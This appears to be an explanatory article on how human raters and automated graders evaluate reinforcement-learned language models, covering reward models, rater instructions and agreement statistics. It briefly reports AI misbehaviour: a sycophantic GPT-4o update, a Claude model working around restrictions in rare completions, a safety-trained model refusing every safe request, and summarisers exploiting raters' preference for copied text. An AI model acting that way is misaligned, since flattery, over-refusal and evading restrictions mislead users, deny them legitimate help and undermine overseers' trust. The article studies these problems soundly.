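# Human evaluation of reinforcement-learned AI models: rater reliability, instructions, and comparison with A/B tests and deployment data

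## What human raters do in training and testing a model

Human evaluation of a language model means asking people to judge what the model writes. People who do this under a developer's instructions are called raters. They may be crowd workers, contractors or specialists such as physicians. Some raters pick the better of two answers, while others score each answer or mark it as unsafe or invented. Developers use these judgements to train the model and then to decide whether it is good and safe enough to release.

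Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but answers questions unreliably, so developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response receives a score (the reward signal), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Software can often score a sum or a computer program by checking the result, but it can't check career advice or a letter of condolence that way, so developers need raters to judge those responses.

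### One prompt through post-training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The models are long obsolete, but later methods are mostly variations on this design. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a text predictor that responded to one question about a piece of code by listing four multiple-choice options without answering it. The researchers wrote prompts to illustrate what customers sent, including "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career."

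A rater first writes a good answer to a prompt. The model learns to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. It then writes several answers to a single prompt, and a rater ranks four to nine of them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, each a judgement of which of two answers is better. Developers collect comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method.

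The comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives one list of career ideas a score of 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose the higher-scoring list 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picks the higher-scoring list and 1.31 if the rater picks the other, so training changes the scores more in the second case. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning alone, and the winner of a comparison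 may still be a poor answer. OpenAI set the zero point by convention at the average score of the answers its raters had written.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes a fresh answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to score higher. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. The quantity that the model learns to raise is, leaving aside a term that some versions added to preserve older skills,

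$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the fraction compares how probable the response is under the model in training and under the earlier model that imitated demonstrations. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate of what raters like. A model free to wander will find answers that the estimate overrates.

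After training, raters also help test the model. Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training, and had raters compare the models' answers. The main result was the win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 85% of the time. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up facts.

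Commercial post-training has since come to use a wider mix of signals and data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with the company's written behaviour guidelines and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists human-preference data among several kinds of training material.

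### Reward, check and the circle between them

If a rater overlooks a fabricated citation during training, the mistake trains the reward model not to penalize fabricated citations, and reinforcement learning may then lead the AI model to produce more of them. The same mistake during testing does not change the AI model, but it gives the person deciding on its release an inflated score.

Developers often buy rating work for training and testing from the same suppliers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions, in a single sentence, workers who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert notes that when a chatbot shows a user two answers side by side, the user's choice may be used to train later models or only to compare the current ones.

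The evidence from InstructGPT is partly circular because the contractors whose comparisons defined a good answer in training also judged the model in the main evaluation. Training pushed the model towards answers that these contractors would prefer, so a high win rate shows that training worked as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that their preferences were the right target.

Rater instructions can introduce an error in training and then hide it in evaluation. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this kind of hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters who follow the same instruction during evaluation will tend to reward the hedging again, which raises the model's win rate.

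The researchers tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it. They hired held-out raters, whose judgements had not trained the model, from the same vendors but without the screening test that the original raters had passed. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the unfamiliar group 69.6% of the time. This drop is small, particularly since the raters themselves agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

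So the model had not just memorised the quirks of a few dozen people, as it might have. But held-out raters from the same vendors, working on the same task, have much in common with the people they replace. If a false statement is hard to spot, a new rater will probably miss it too. Neither group wrote the prompts, and held-out raters can't tell any better than the original ones whether a person asking for career ideas is an exhausted nurse or an out-of-work actor. The researchers also acknowledged that their own preferences entered the data, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, and replacing the raters doesn't remove that influence.

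Evaluation also becomes less circular when it uses evidence other than the preferences raters expressed in training. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first in training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When a question has a known right answer, raters can check a response against it as well as judging the impression it makes.

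### What people check before release

Comparisons by paid raters remain the basic human check, and they range from quick choices to demanding professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. The experts' written reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude lost most often because it failed to follow instructions. Authorship was not always hidden, because Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

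In safety labelling, raters judge whether a response breaks a rule, which must be worded narrowly enough for them to apply. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to guess how somebody would later use the text. They replaced it with questions that raters could answer from the text alone, such as whether the response contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

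In hands-on testing, experts examine a model without a fixed list of questions. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model to catch what formal tests miss, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". Red teaming is a form of hands-on testing in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. At Google DeepMind, specialists outside the team that develops the model do the manual red teaming.

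All of this can happen before any user sees the model. Tests at that stage, whether by people or by software, are called offline evaluations. An A/B test gives the new model to randomly chosen users and the old one to others, then compares the outcomes. Production traffic is the conversations that users have with a released model. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a full launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

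### Automated graders and the people around them

By 2026, automated graders had replaced people for most of the scoring in several of these published evaluations. An automated grader is a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. People write the criteria beforehand and inspect a portion of the results afterwards.

Anthropic divides the work of safety testing between people and models. For multi-turn conversations, policy experts specify a simulated user's identity, goals and tactics. A Claude model plays that user, and a rubric for the particular risk determines the grade. A broader audit runs about 4,100 sessions from a mostly human-written list of some 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scores every session on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

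People still have to read the transcripts, because a score alone does not distinguish a model that assists with harm from one that gives practical advice on reducing it. On single harmful requests, without the product's usual instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. Many of the failing answers actively discouraged drug use but lost marks under deliberately strict grading because they included practical detail about reducing harm.

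The table of content-safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) contains only automated evaluations. Staff reviewed the responses that the automated graders had flagged and found them "overwhelmingly" to be false alarms or minor cases. This review doesn't show how many bad responses the graders missed, because finding that out requires reading some unflagged responses too. Manual red teaming covers part of that gap.

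Automated graders also supply rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 items, which it sorted into essential, important and optional points and pitfalls. The rubric then served as the reward function, without costly human annotation. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding responses on which the judges disagreed strongly beat the best single judge, while simple averaging did not.

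The usual way to validate an automated grader is to compare it with people. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, had two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, decide whether responses met the items of a rubric. It used the agreement between the groups as the standard for its automated grader. This standard is sensible but limited, since a grader that matches physicians perfectly will also match their oversights. Patwardhan and colleagues' grader agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with one another, but they offer it only as a proxy for expert judgement.

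Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, at least outside the companies that build them. There is still a market for human judgement, and a modest contract for comparisons costs around $500,000. Lambert's *Lecture 8* reports that Arena, a company whose public site lets visitors choose between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

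### Consistency, accuracy and prediction

Anyone who relies on human ratings needs to know whether they are consistent, whether they measure what matters, and whether they predict what happens after the model is released.

Reliability is how consistent judgements are when different raters make them or when the same rater repeats them. Validity is how well judgements measure the intended quality, such as correctness or safety. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, if two raters without access to a legal database approve 100 responses that each cite a nonexistent court case, they agree perfectly but are wrong every time.

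Hiring more raters reduces random errors but not errors that all the raters share. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 84% of the time, and a larger group would do better still. If all five are wrong about the same responses for the same reason, their majority verdict is no better than a single rater's.

Raters can judge the responses in front of them consistently and correctly, but their ratings may still be a poor guide to deployment, where users bring other prompts, longer conversations and their own circumstances. A/B tests with real users can also miss problems. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in an A/B test, then began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of truth or their interests. Raters are also unlikely to see very rare behaviour.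 Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found Claude Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, raters who read 1,000 randomly chosen responses would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

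## Writing the instructions and the question raters answer

Before anyone can measure how consistent or accurate raters are, evaluation designers must decide which quality raters will judge, what to do when two qualities conflict, how to classify borderline cases, and what form the answers will take. Changing any of these choices can change a model's score even if the model stays the same.

### Which quality to judge

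Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a small OpenAI model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. It reproduced whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters even preferred a simple program that copied the first three sentences to the trained model, in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news ones.

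The instructions partly explain why raters favored copied text. The researchers asked for a summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and they told raters to mark down any information missing from the source. The instructions didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. When the researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, they found the copying model accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, so a rater who followed the instructions exactly would often have chosen the copied text.

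That still doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that raters were using copying as a shortcut for judging accuracy. A rater can quickly see whether a sentence appears in the source, and one that does is usually accurate. The researchers wanted more than accuracy but hadn't written that down, and they missed the shortcut because judgements went into training almost as soon as raters made them.

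A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began by defining a good summary more narrowly, as one that faithfully conveyed the post to somebody who would read only the summary. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. They also trained raters closely and sent them work in large batches, which left time to check it.

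In the later project, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). In the 2019 project, two researchers picked the same summary or continuation out of four about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a rater did so only 38% to 46% of the time (the paper's text and table give different figures within that range). Choosing from four is harder than choosing from two, so the percentages can't be compared directly across projects, but the gap between raters and researchers within each project can be, and it had closed by the later one. It is hard to say how much of that came from better instructions, because the team changed how it trained and monitored raters at the same time.

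An accident in the 2019 project showed how precisely training can carry raters' instructions into a model's behavior. For a task about cheerful writing, the team had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A coding error then reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept. By the end of training, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

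Leaving a quality out of the instructions can matter just as much. For example, OpenAI did not ask its expert testers to look for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Ranking qualities that conflict

When raters compare two responses, each is usually better in some ways and worse in others. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters an ordered list of what makes a good summary: capturing the essence of the post first, then clarity and accuracy, and style last. They told raters that there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn through practice and feedback.

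The instructions left open how much longer a summary could be in exchange for covering slightly more. The trained models wrote longer summaries than people had. When the researchers adjusted for length, raters' preference for the models over the human summaries fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Some of the apparent gain in quality therefore came from raters preferring longer summaries, which the instructions had neither encouraged nor ruled out.

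InstructGPT's raters were told to prioritise helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, a change that could reverse a rater's verdict. Suppose someone asks how to open the padlock on a neighbour's shed. A rater following the training priorities would prefer clear instructions to a refusal, while one following the evaluation priorities would probably prefer the refusal. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". They put helpfulness first in training because otherwise they would have had to decide when the model should refuse, and different applications carry different risks. They also worried that a model taught to refuse might turn down innocent requests.

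So the reward could favour a response that evaluators would later mark down. That was a reasonable way to postpone a hard decision, but as a result "raters preferred this response" means different things in the two sets of data.

As an exception, the evaluation instructions told raters to choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For example, if one answer about removing red wine from a carpet gives a complete method but gets the waiting time slightly wrong, and another is correct but too vague to use, raters should choose the complete one. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, they should choose the vague one. Raters still had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant.

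Adding rules doesn't necessarily leave raters with less to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) sorts comparisons by whether the principles all favour one response, conflict, or don't favour either. Raters need discretion in the last two cases. Adding principles makes it more likely that at least one applies, but also that two conflict. Making principles more specific reduces conflict, at the risk that none applies. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses this work, a large part of the data used to align models requires such discretion, and annotators sometimes disagree even when the principles all favour the same response.

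### Settling borderline cases

Consider a safety instruction that sounds clear enough:

> Mark the response unsafe if it contains dangerous information.

A user asks which cleaning products they should never mix. The model replies that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, and that anyone who has mixed them by accident should leave the room and get fresh air. Two raters both follow the instruction but disagree about whether this reply is safe. One marks it unsafe because it names two household products that make a poisonous gas, and the other marks it safe because its warning helps people avoid an accident.

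Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 responses in a test are warnings of this sort and 900 are plainly safe. The model's unsafe rate would be 10% if every rater looked only at what a response contains, and zero if every rater considered what the information is for. If the raters were evenly split and each response went to one of them at random, the rate would be about 5%. A developer that hired different raters between two releases could therefore measure a large improvement even if the model hadn't changed.

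A rewrite can settle the case:

> Mark the response unsafe if it would help someone cause harm more than a product's warning label would. Naming products that people should not mix, and saying why, is safe. Giving quantities, ways to produce more gas or ways to expose another person to it is unsafe, whatever reason the user gives.

Both raters should now mark the answer safe. The policy's writer has made the decision, and its critics can see it and argue with it. They may have a point, since a company whose product is for young teenagers might want a stricter rule. If raters agree on a bad rule, they will just apply it consistently. Anthropic faced a similar choice over practical advice for drug users and deliberately graded it strictly.

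No set of instructions anticipates everything, so raters also need guidance for cases the instructions don't cover. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. For rude or offensive text, they used a three-point scale whose middle value covered text that was slightly toxic or that some people might consider toxic. They also let raters skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. Skipping spares raters from guessing, but it removes some of the hardest prompts from the data, and a released model still has to respond to such prompts.

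When the instructions leave gaps, raters fill them from their own experience. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters at OpenAI who ranked responses to people talking about self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. Someone who read only the scores would not see this problem.

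The same project's instructions also had a less obvious gap. The raters knew the safety policy well and had labelled similar material for months. For each prompt, they collected four responses of varying quality and scored them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for variety but didn't say how often the bad responses to a safe prompt should include an unnecessary refusal, and only about a third of safe prompts had one. Across the reward model's whole dataset, three times as many refusals were marked good as bad.

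The model trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set and got a perfect safety score. The data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The labels could all have been correct, but the instructions had not specified which examples to collect. The researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal and trained a new model. In a human evaluation, it produced no disallowed content but still refused about 15% of acceptable requests.

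### Comparison, score, rubric or rule

A tenant asks how to get a deposit back. Response A advises writing to the landlord and photographing the flat, and cites a law that doesn't exist. Response B advises only writing to the landlord. The same person could judge these responses in several ways.

A rater asked which response is better may well choose A, because it is fuller and sounds authoritative. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rater might give A a 6 and B a 4. A rubric might give 5 points for advice to write, 3 for advice to take photographs and minus 10 for an invented law, so that A scores −2 and B scores 5. If the question is whether the response cites a law that doesn't exist, A fails and B passes. Only the rubric and the yes-or-no question require the rater to check the citation.

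Comparisons suit judgements that people find hard to put on a scale. Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score from 1 to 10. Good raters used the scale differently, so the researchers had to adjust their scores before combining them. Scores bunched around 7 and 8, and a careless rater could pass quality control by scoring everything in that range. Scores also drifted as the model changed, because raters adjusted to what they had been seeing. In artificial tests, comparisons were almost as useful as exact numbers, so the researchers switched to them.

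Scores have an advantage for release decisions because they can show that neither response is good enough. Fixed descriptions of the points on the scale reduce differences between raters. Stiennon and colleagues capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it contained anything, however small, that the post didn't support. The cap limits how far raters' scores can differ when they disagree about how much a small unsupported claim matters.

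Many developers assume that comparing responses gives cleaner data than rating them separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (CoMeDi workshop, 2025), using 720 conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, each with two possible responses. Half the conversations concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. Thirty-three computer science graduate students rated each response alone from 1 to 5, and at another time chose the better of the two and said how much better it was. Two students judged each conversation in both formats.

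The table shows the agreement between the two students. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the single ratings, the preferred response is the one with the higher score.

| Agreement between two raters | Single ratings | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on the numerical scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
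| Same preference, or at least one rater had none | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa on the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format proved better. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous. They deliberately kept the instructions vague, telling students to judge "quality" without defining it, so the experiment is a fair test of the format alone but a weaker guide to how professional raters work with detailed rules.

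A student's preference in the comparison matched the preference implied by the same student's single ratings only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people agreed. The two formats also produced large disagreements on mostly different conversations, with only about a quarter overlapping. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the formats may measure different things, but the students didn't repeat either format, so some of the mismatch could be ordinary day-to-day inconsistency.

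Dropping the conversations with the largest disagreements raised kappa on the scores to about 0.7 in both formats. This may help someone who wants clean training data, but dropping disagreements always raises kappa, so the increase doesn't show that the raters had become more reliable.

The option to call a tie needs its own instruction. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters compared 120 pairs of answers, and the analysis used the five raters who agreed best. In 63% of the disagreements between two of these raters, one called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Most of the disagreement was about how large a difference must be to count, which instructions can at least address. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. Stiennon and colleagues instead used a nine-point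 scale on which raters marked how confident they were that one summary was better.

In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, trained raters gave exactly the same severity on a four-point scale only 53% to 55% of the time, but came within one point of each other 92% to 95% of the time. The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because two people choosing at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time. The raters also cited the rules they thought the model had broken. These citations overlapped little overall, but among pairs who agreed on severity the overlap was above 0.8, where 1 means identical lists. The raters saw much the same faults but differed on how serious they were, so for a test like this, worked examples of each severity level would probably help more than another definition of sycophancy.

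A rubric breaks quality into items and gives each a weight, which shows the reasons for the final score. In a study of public views on how models should behave, OpenAI had people rank several responses, then rate six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). People could also add their own criteria, which helps cover anything the rubric's author forgot. But only the person who wrote such a criterion rated it, so we can't tell whether others would have agreed. Rubrics also take a lot of work, since medical rubrics like those in *Rubrics as Rewards* need a separate list for every question. A fault that isn't on the list doesn't lower the response's score.

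The best evidence for asking about one rule at a time comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with the help of web searches. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, such as bans on threatening statements and financial advice. They had people try to provoke harmful behaviour in about 1,080 conversations, then had other raters judge these conversations in two ways. In the first, raters judged whether the model had said anything that someone could consider harmful. In the second, they judged each harm rule separately, and the researchers counted a conversation as harmful if the model had broken any of these rules.

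Agreement was 0.37 on the general question and 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule, on a scale similar to kappa. The margins of error (0.29 to 0.46 and 0.47 to 0.59) come close to overlapping but don't. The improvement is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain, and 0.53 is still far from consensus.

Specific rules also changed what people looked for. People trying to provoke any kind of harm seldom thought of asking for financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as an example. People assigned the rule against financial advice found violations much more often. However, the general approach turned up harms that none of the specific rules covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations, so it makes sense to include one open question alongside the specific ones.

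Raters who read one conversation at a time can't see faults that only appear across many conversations, whatever question the raters are asked. For example, Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when people asked about notable scientists.

Mu and colleagues replaced human raters with an automated grader that judged narrow yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" and a check for judgemental language. They had noticed that language models are more accurate at classifying one small feature than at applying a whole policy. The model trained this way avoided disallowed content in 97% of responses and answered 97% of acceptable requests, while the model trained on the repaired human labels avoided disallowed content in 100% of responses but answered 85% of acceptable requests. Because both the judge and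 the question changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the question format. The researchers also expect the method to work less well for qualities that are difficult to reduce to simple statements, such as how good an essay is.

### What raters see while they judge

Before showing raters the original post, Stiennon and colleagues had them read each summary and write down what they took it to mean. This put raters in the position of the summary's intended reader. Someone who has just read the post can easily make sense of a garbled summary that would confuse a reader who has only the summary. The researchers found that having raters write down their interpretation first exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

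Sparrow's interface showed the model's answer beside a passage the model had found on the web, so raters could check a claim without doing their own research. Glaese and colleagues considered this helpful but noted that raters often lack the background to tell whether the evidence supports the answer. The passage also calls for caution because the model's own search produced it.

Much of the remaining design work is about managing raters' attention. Ziegler and colleagues showed four options at a time so that raters read the source once for several judgements. To prevent fatigue, Glaese and colleagues limited each rater to five rules per conversation when comparing general and specific questions. InstructGPT's raters scored each output and answered the yes-or-no questions about it before ranking the outputs, which gave them a reason to look for particular faults before forming an overall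 impression. For their final human evaluation, Mu and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled the responses so that no model would consistently benefit from its reputation or position.

### Instructions and published behaviour documents

Some developers now publish the standards they want their models to meet. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was meant partly as a guide for researchers and raters producing data for reinforcement learning, and it drew on private documents that OpenAI had already used for that purpose. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions and resolve conflicts, written so that users and policymakers can read it too.

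Publishing a document like OpenAI's Model Spec lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated intentions, but it doesn't ensure that two raters will apply the document the same way. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed over 1,000 people and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. But people can approve of a principle and still disagree about whether a particular response violates it.

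*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared human annotators with language models working from the same detailed written definitions, and concluded that people struggle with that level of detail. The annotators fell back on intuition and often assigned one category where several applied. The models followed the text more faithfully, and panels of models using detailed definitions cut the disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. However, models that agree can still share the same misreading of a text. The study recommends that people write the definitions and resolve disputed cases, while models do the routine labelling.

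Models also have trouble applying these documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification and agreed only moderately, because they interpreted its principles and wording differently. In some scenarios, the principles conflicted directly. In others, very different responses all complied, so the specification gave no basis for choosing the best one. A document written to guide a model on every subject is probably too general to give to raters unedited. They need the relevant part, with examples and guidance on which principle takes priority in the conflicts they are likely to meet.

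### Screening, practice and calibration

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT measured how often candidate raters agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on both measures and 6 out of 7 for the written responses.

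Candidates are more likely to score well by luck when such a test is short. A candidate who would agree with the researchers 65% of the time in the long run has about a 25% chance of reaching 75% on a 20-item test, but only about a 2% chance on a 100-item test.

It isn't clear how much the screening achieved. The held-out raters, who had skipped the test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, and the raters who had passed it agreed 73% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made the group more consistent. But the test was meant to find people who were sensitive to harmful content and shared the researchers' judgement, and agreement among raters doesn't show whether it did.

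Practice items teach raters the standard as well as testing them on it. Stiennon and colleagues paid new raters to label a shared set of summaries. On some items, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers stayed on. After that, 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared pool, which let the team compare raters and show them where they had disagreed.

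Hidden test items can stop working as the model changes. For the 2019 summaries, the data company Scale AI mixed items with known answers into the ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. It built these items from the original model's output, so they began to look different from the ordinary items as training changed the model's writing. A rater could in principle have learned to recognise them.

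In a calibration session, raters label the same items separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. When Stiennon and colleagues labeled comparisons alone, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of that gain comes from people pointing out what others have missed. Glaese and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which one researcher wrongly says Sparrow assumed a user's sex, a colleague corrects the mistake, and a third notices a different flaw that both had overlooked. Some of the gain may come from people giving way to a confident colleague, so it is worth recording each rater's first answer before the discussion starts. Adding the agreed decision to the instructions as an example keeps the next group of raters from having the same argument.

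The checking has to continue for as long as the rating does. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first could reply, so a rater who was right could say so. Mu and colleagues reviewed a sample of labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions, and had to explain with concrete examples what they meant by "diverse" responses. A clearer instruction improves only later labels, so the team may have to discard or redo the earlier ones.

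Raters' standards can also shift while the instructions stay the same. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters in most batches compare summaries from an early model with summaries written by people. Neither source changed, so if raters had begun to prefer one more often, their standards would probably have shifted. The preference stayed roughly constant.

In this project, the reward model became no more accurate when the researchers left out workers with poor agreement, and it got worse when they left out low-confidence judgements. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for only one judgement per comparison, because it preferred to spend the money on covering more summaries.

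## Measuring agreement and the uncertainty it leaves

Once the instructions are written, a developer can give the same responses to two raters and see how often they agree. Summarising the result in a single number takes some care, because standard statistics can give opposite impressions of the same judgements. The developer then has to work out how much the raters' mistakes could have changed a win rate, and whether they could have hidden a rare harm.

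### Four statistics for the same judgements

Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 chatbot responses and flag the unsafe ones. Each flags 30, and 12 responses appear on both lists.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Rater A passes | 18 | 952 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of responses that get the same label from both raters. Here it is (12 + 952) / 1,000, or 96.4%. This high figure comes almost entirely from the 952 responses that neither rater flagged. Two raters who each flagged 30 responses at random would agree on about 94.2% of the 1,000.

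Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged at random at their observed rate. In the example $p_e = 0.03 \times 0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.97 = 0.9418$, so kappa is 0.0222 / 0.0582, or 0.38. This means the raters' agreement was 38% of the way from chance to perfect. The estimate is rough because it depends on few flags, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.54.

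Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if all the labels were shuffled. Alpha is also 0.38 here. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters, with raters who each labelled only some of the responses, and with ordered scales on which confusing 1 with 5 is worse than confusing 4 with 5.

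Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels,

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of responses that the raters flag. With $\pi = 0.03$, chance agreement is only 0.058 and AC1 is 0.96.

Kappa (0.38) and AC1 (0.96) differ only because they define chance agreement differently. Kappa compares the raters with a pair who label everything at random, and such a pair would agree almost always when flags are rare. AC1 follows Gwet's reasoning that raters guess only on hard cases, and that very lopsided labels suggest few cases were hard. If the raters had flagged half the responses and still agreed on 96.4%, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.93.

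AC1 can be badly misleading in safety work. If the two raters had each flagged 30 responses with none in common, raw agreement would still be 94% and AC1 would still be 0.94, while kappa would drop to −0.03. A developer who wants to know whether raters find the same unsafe responses should look at kappa or just report the overlap. Here, when one rater flagged a response, the other also flagged it 40% of the time. Raw agreement and AC1 are more useful for estimating how often a second rater would have changed a label.

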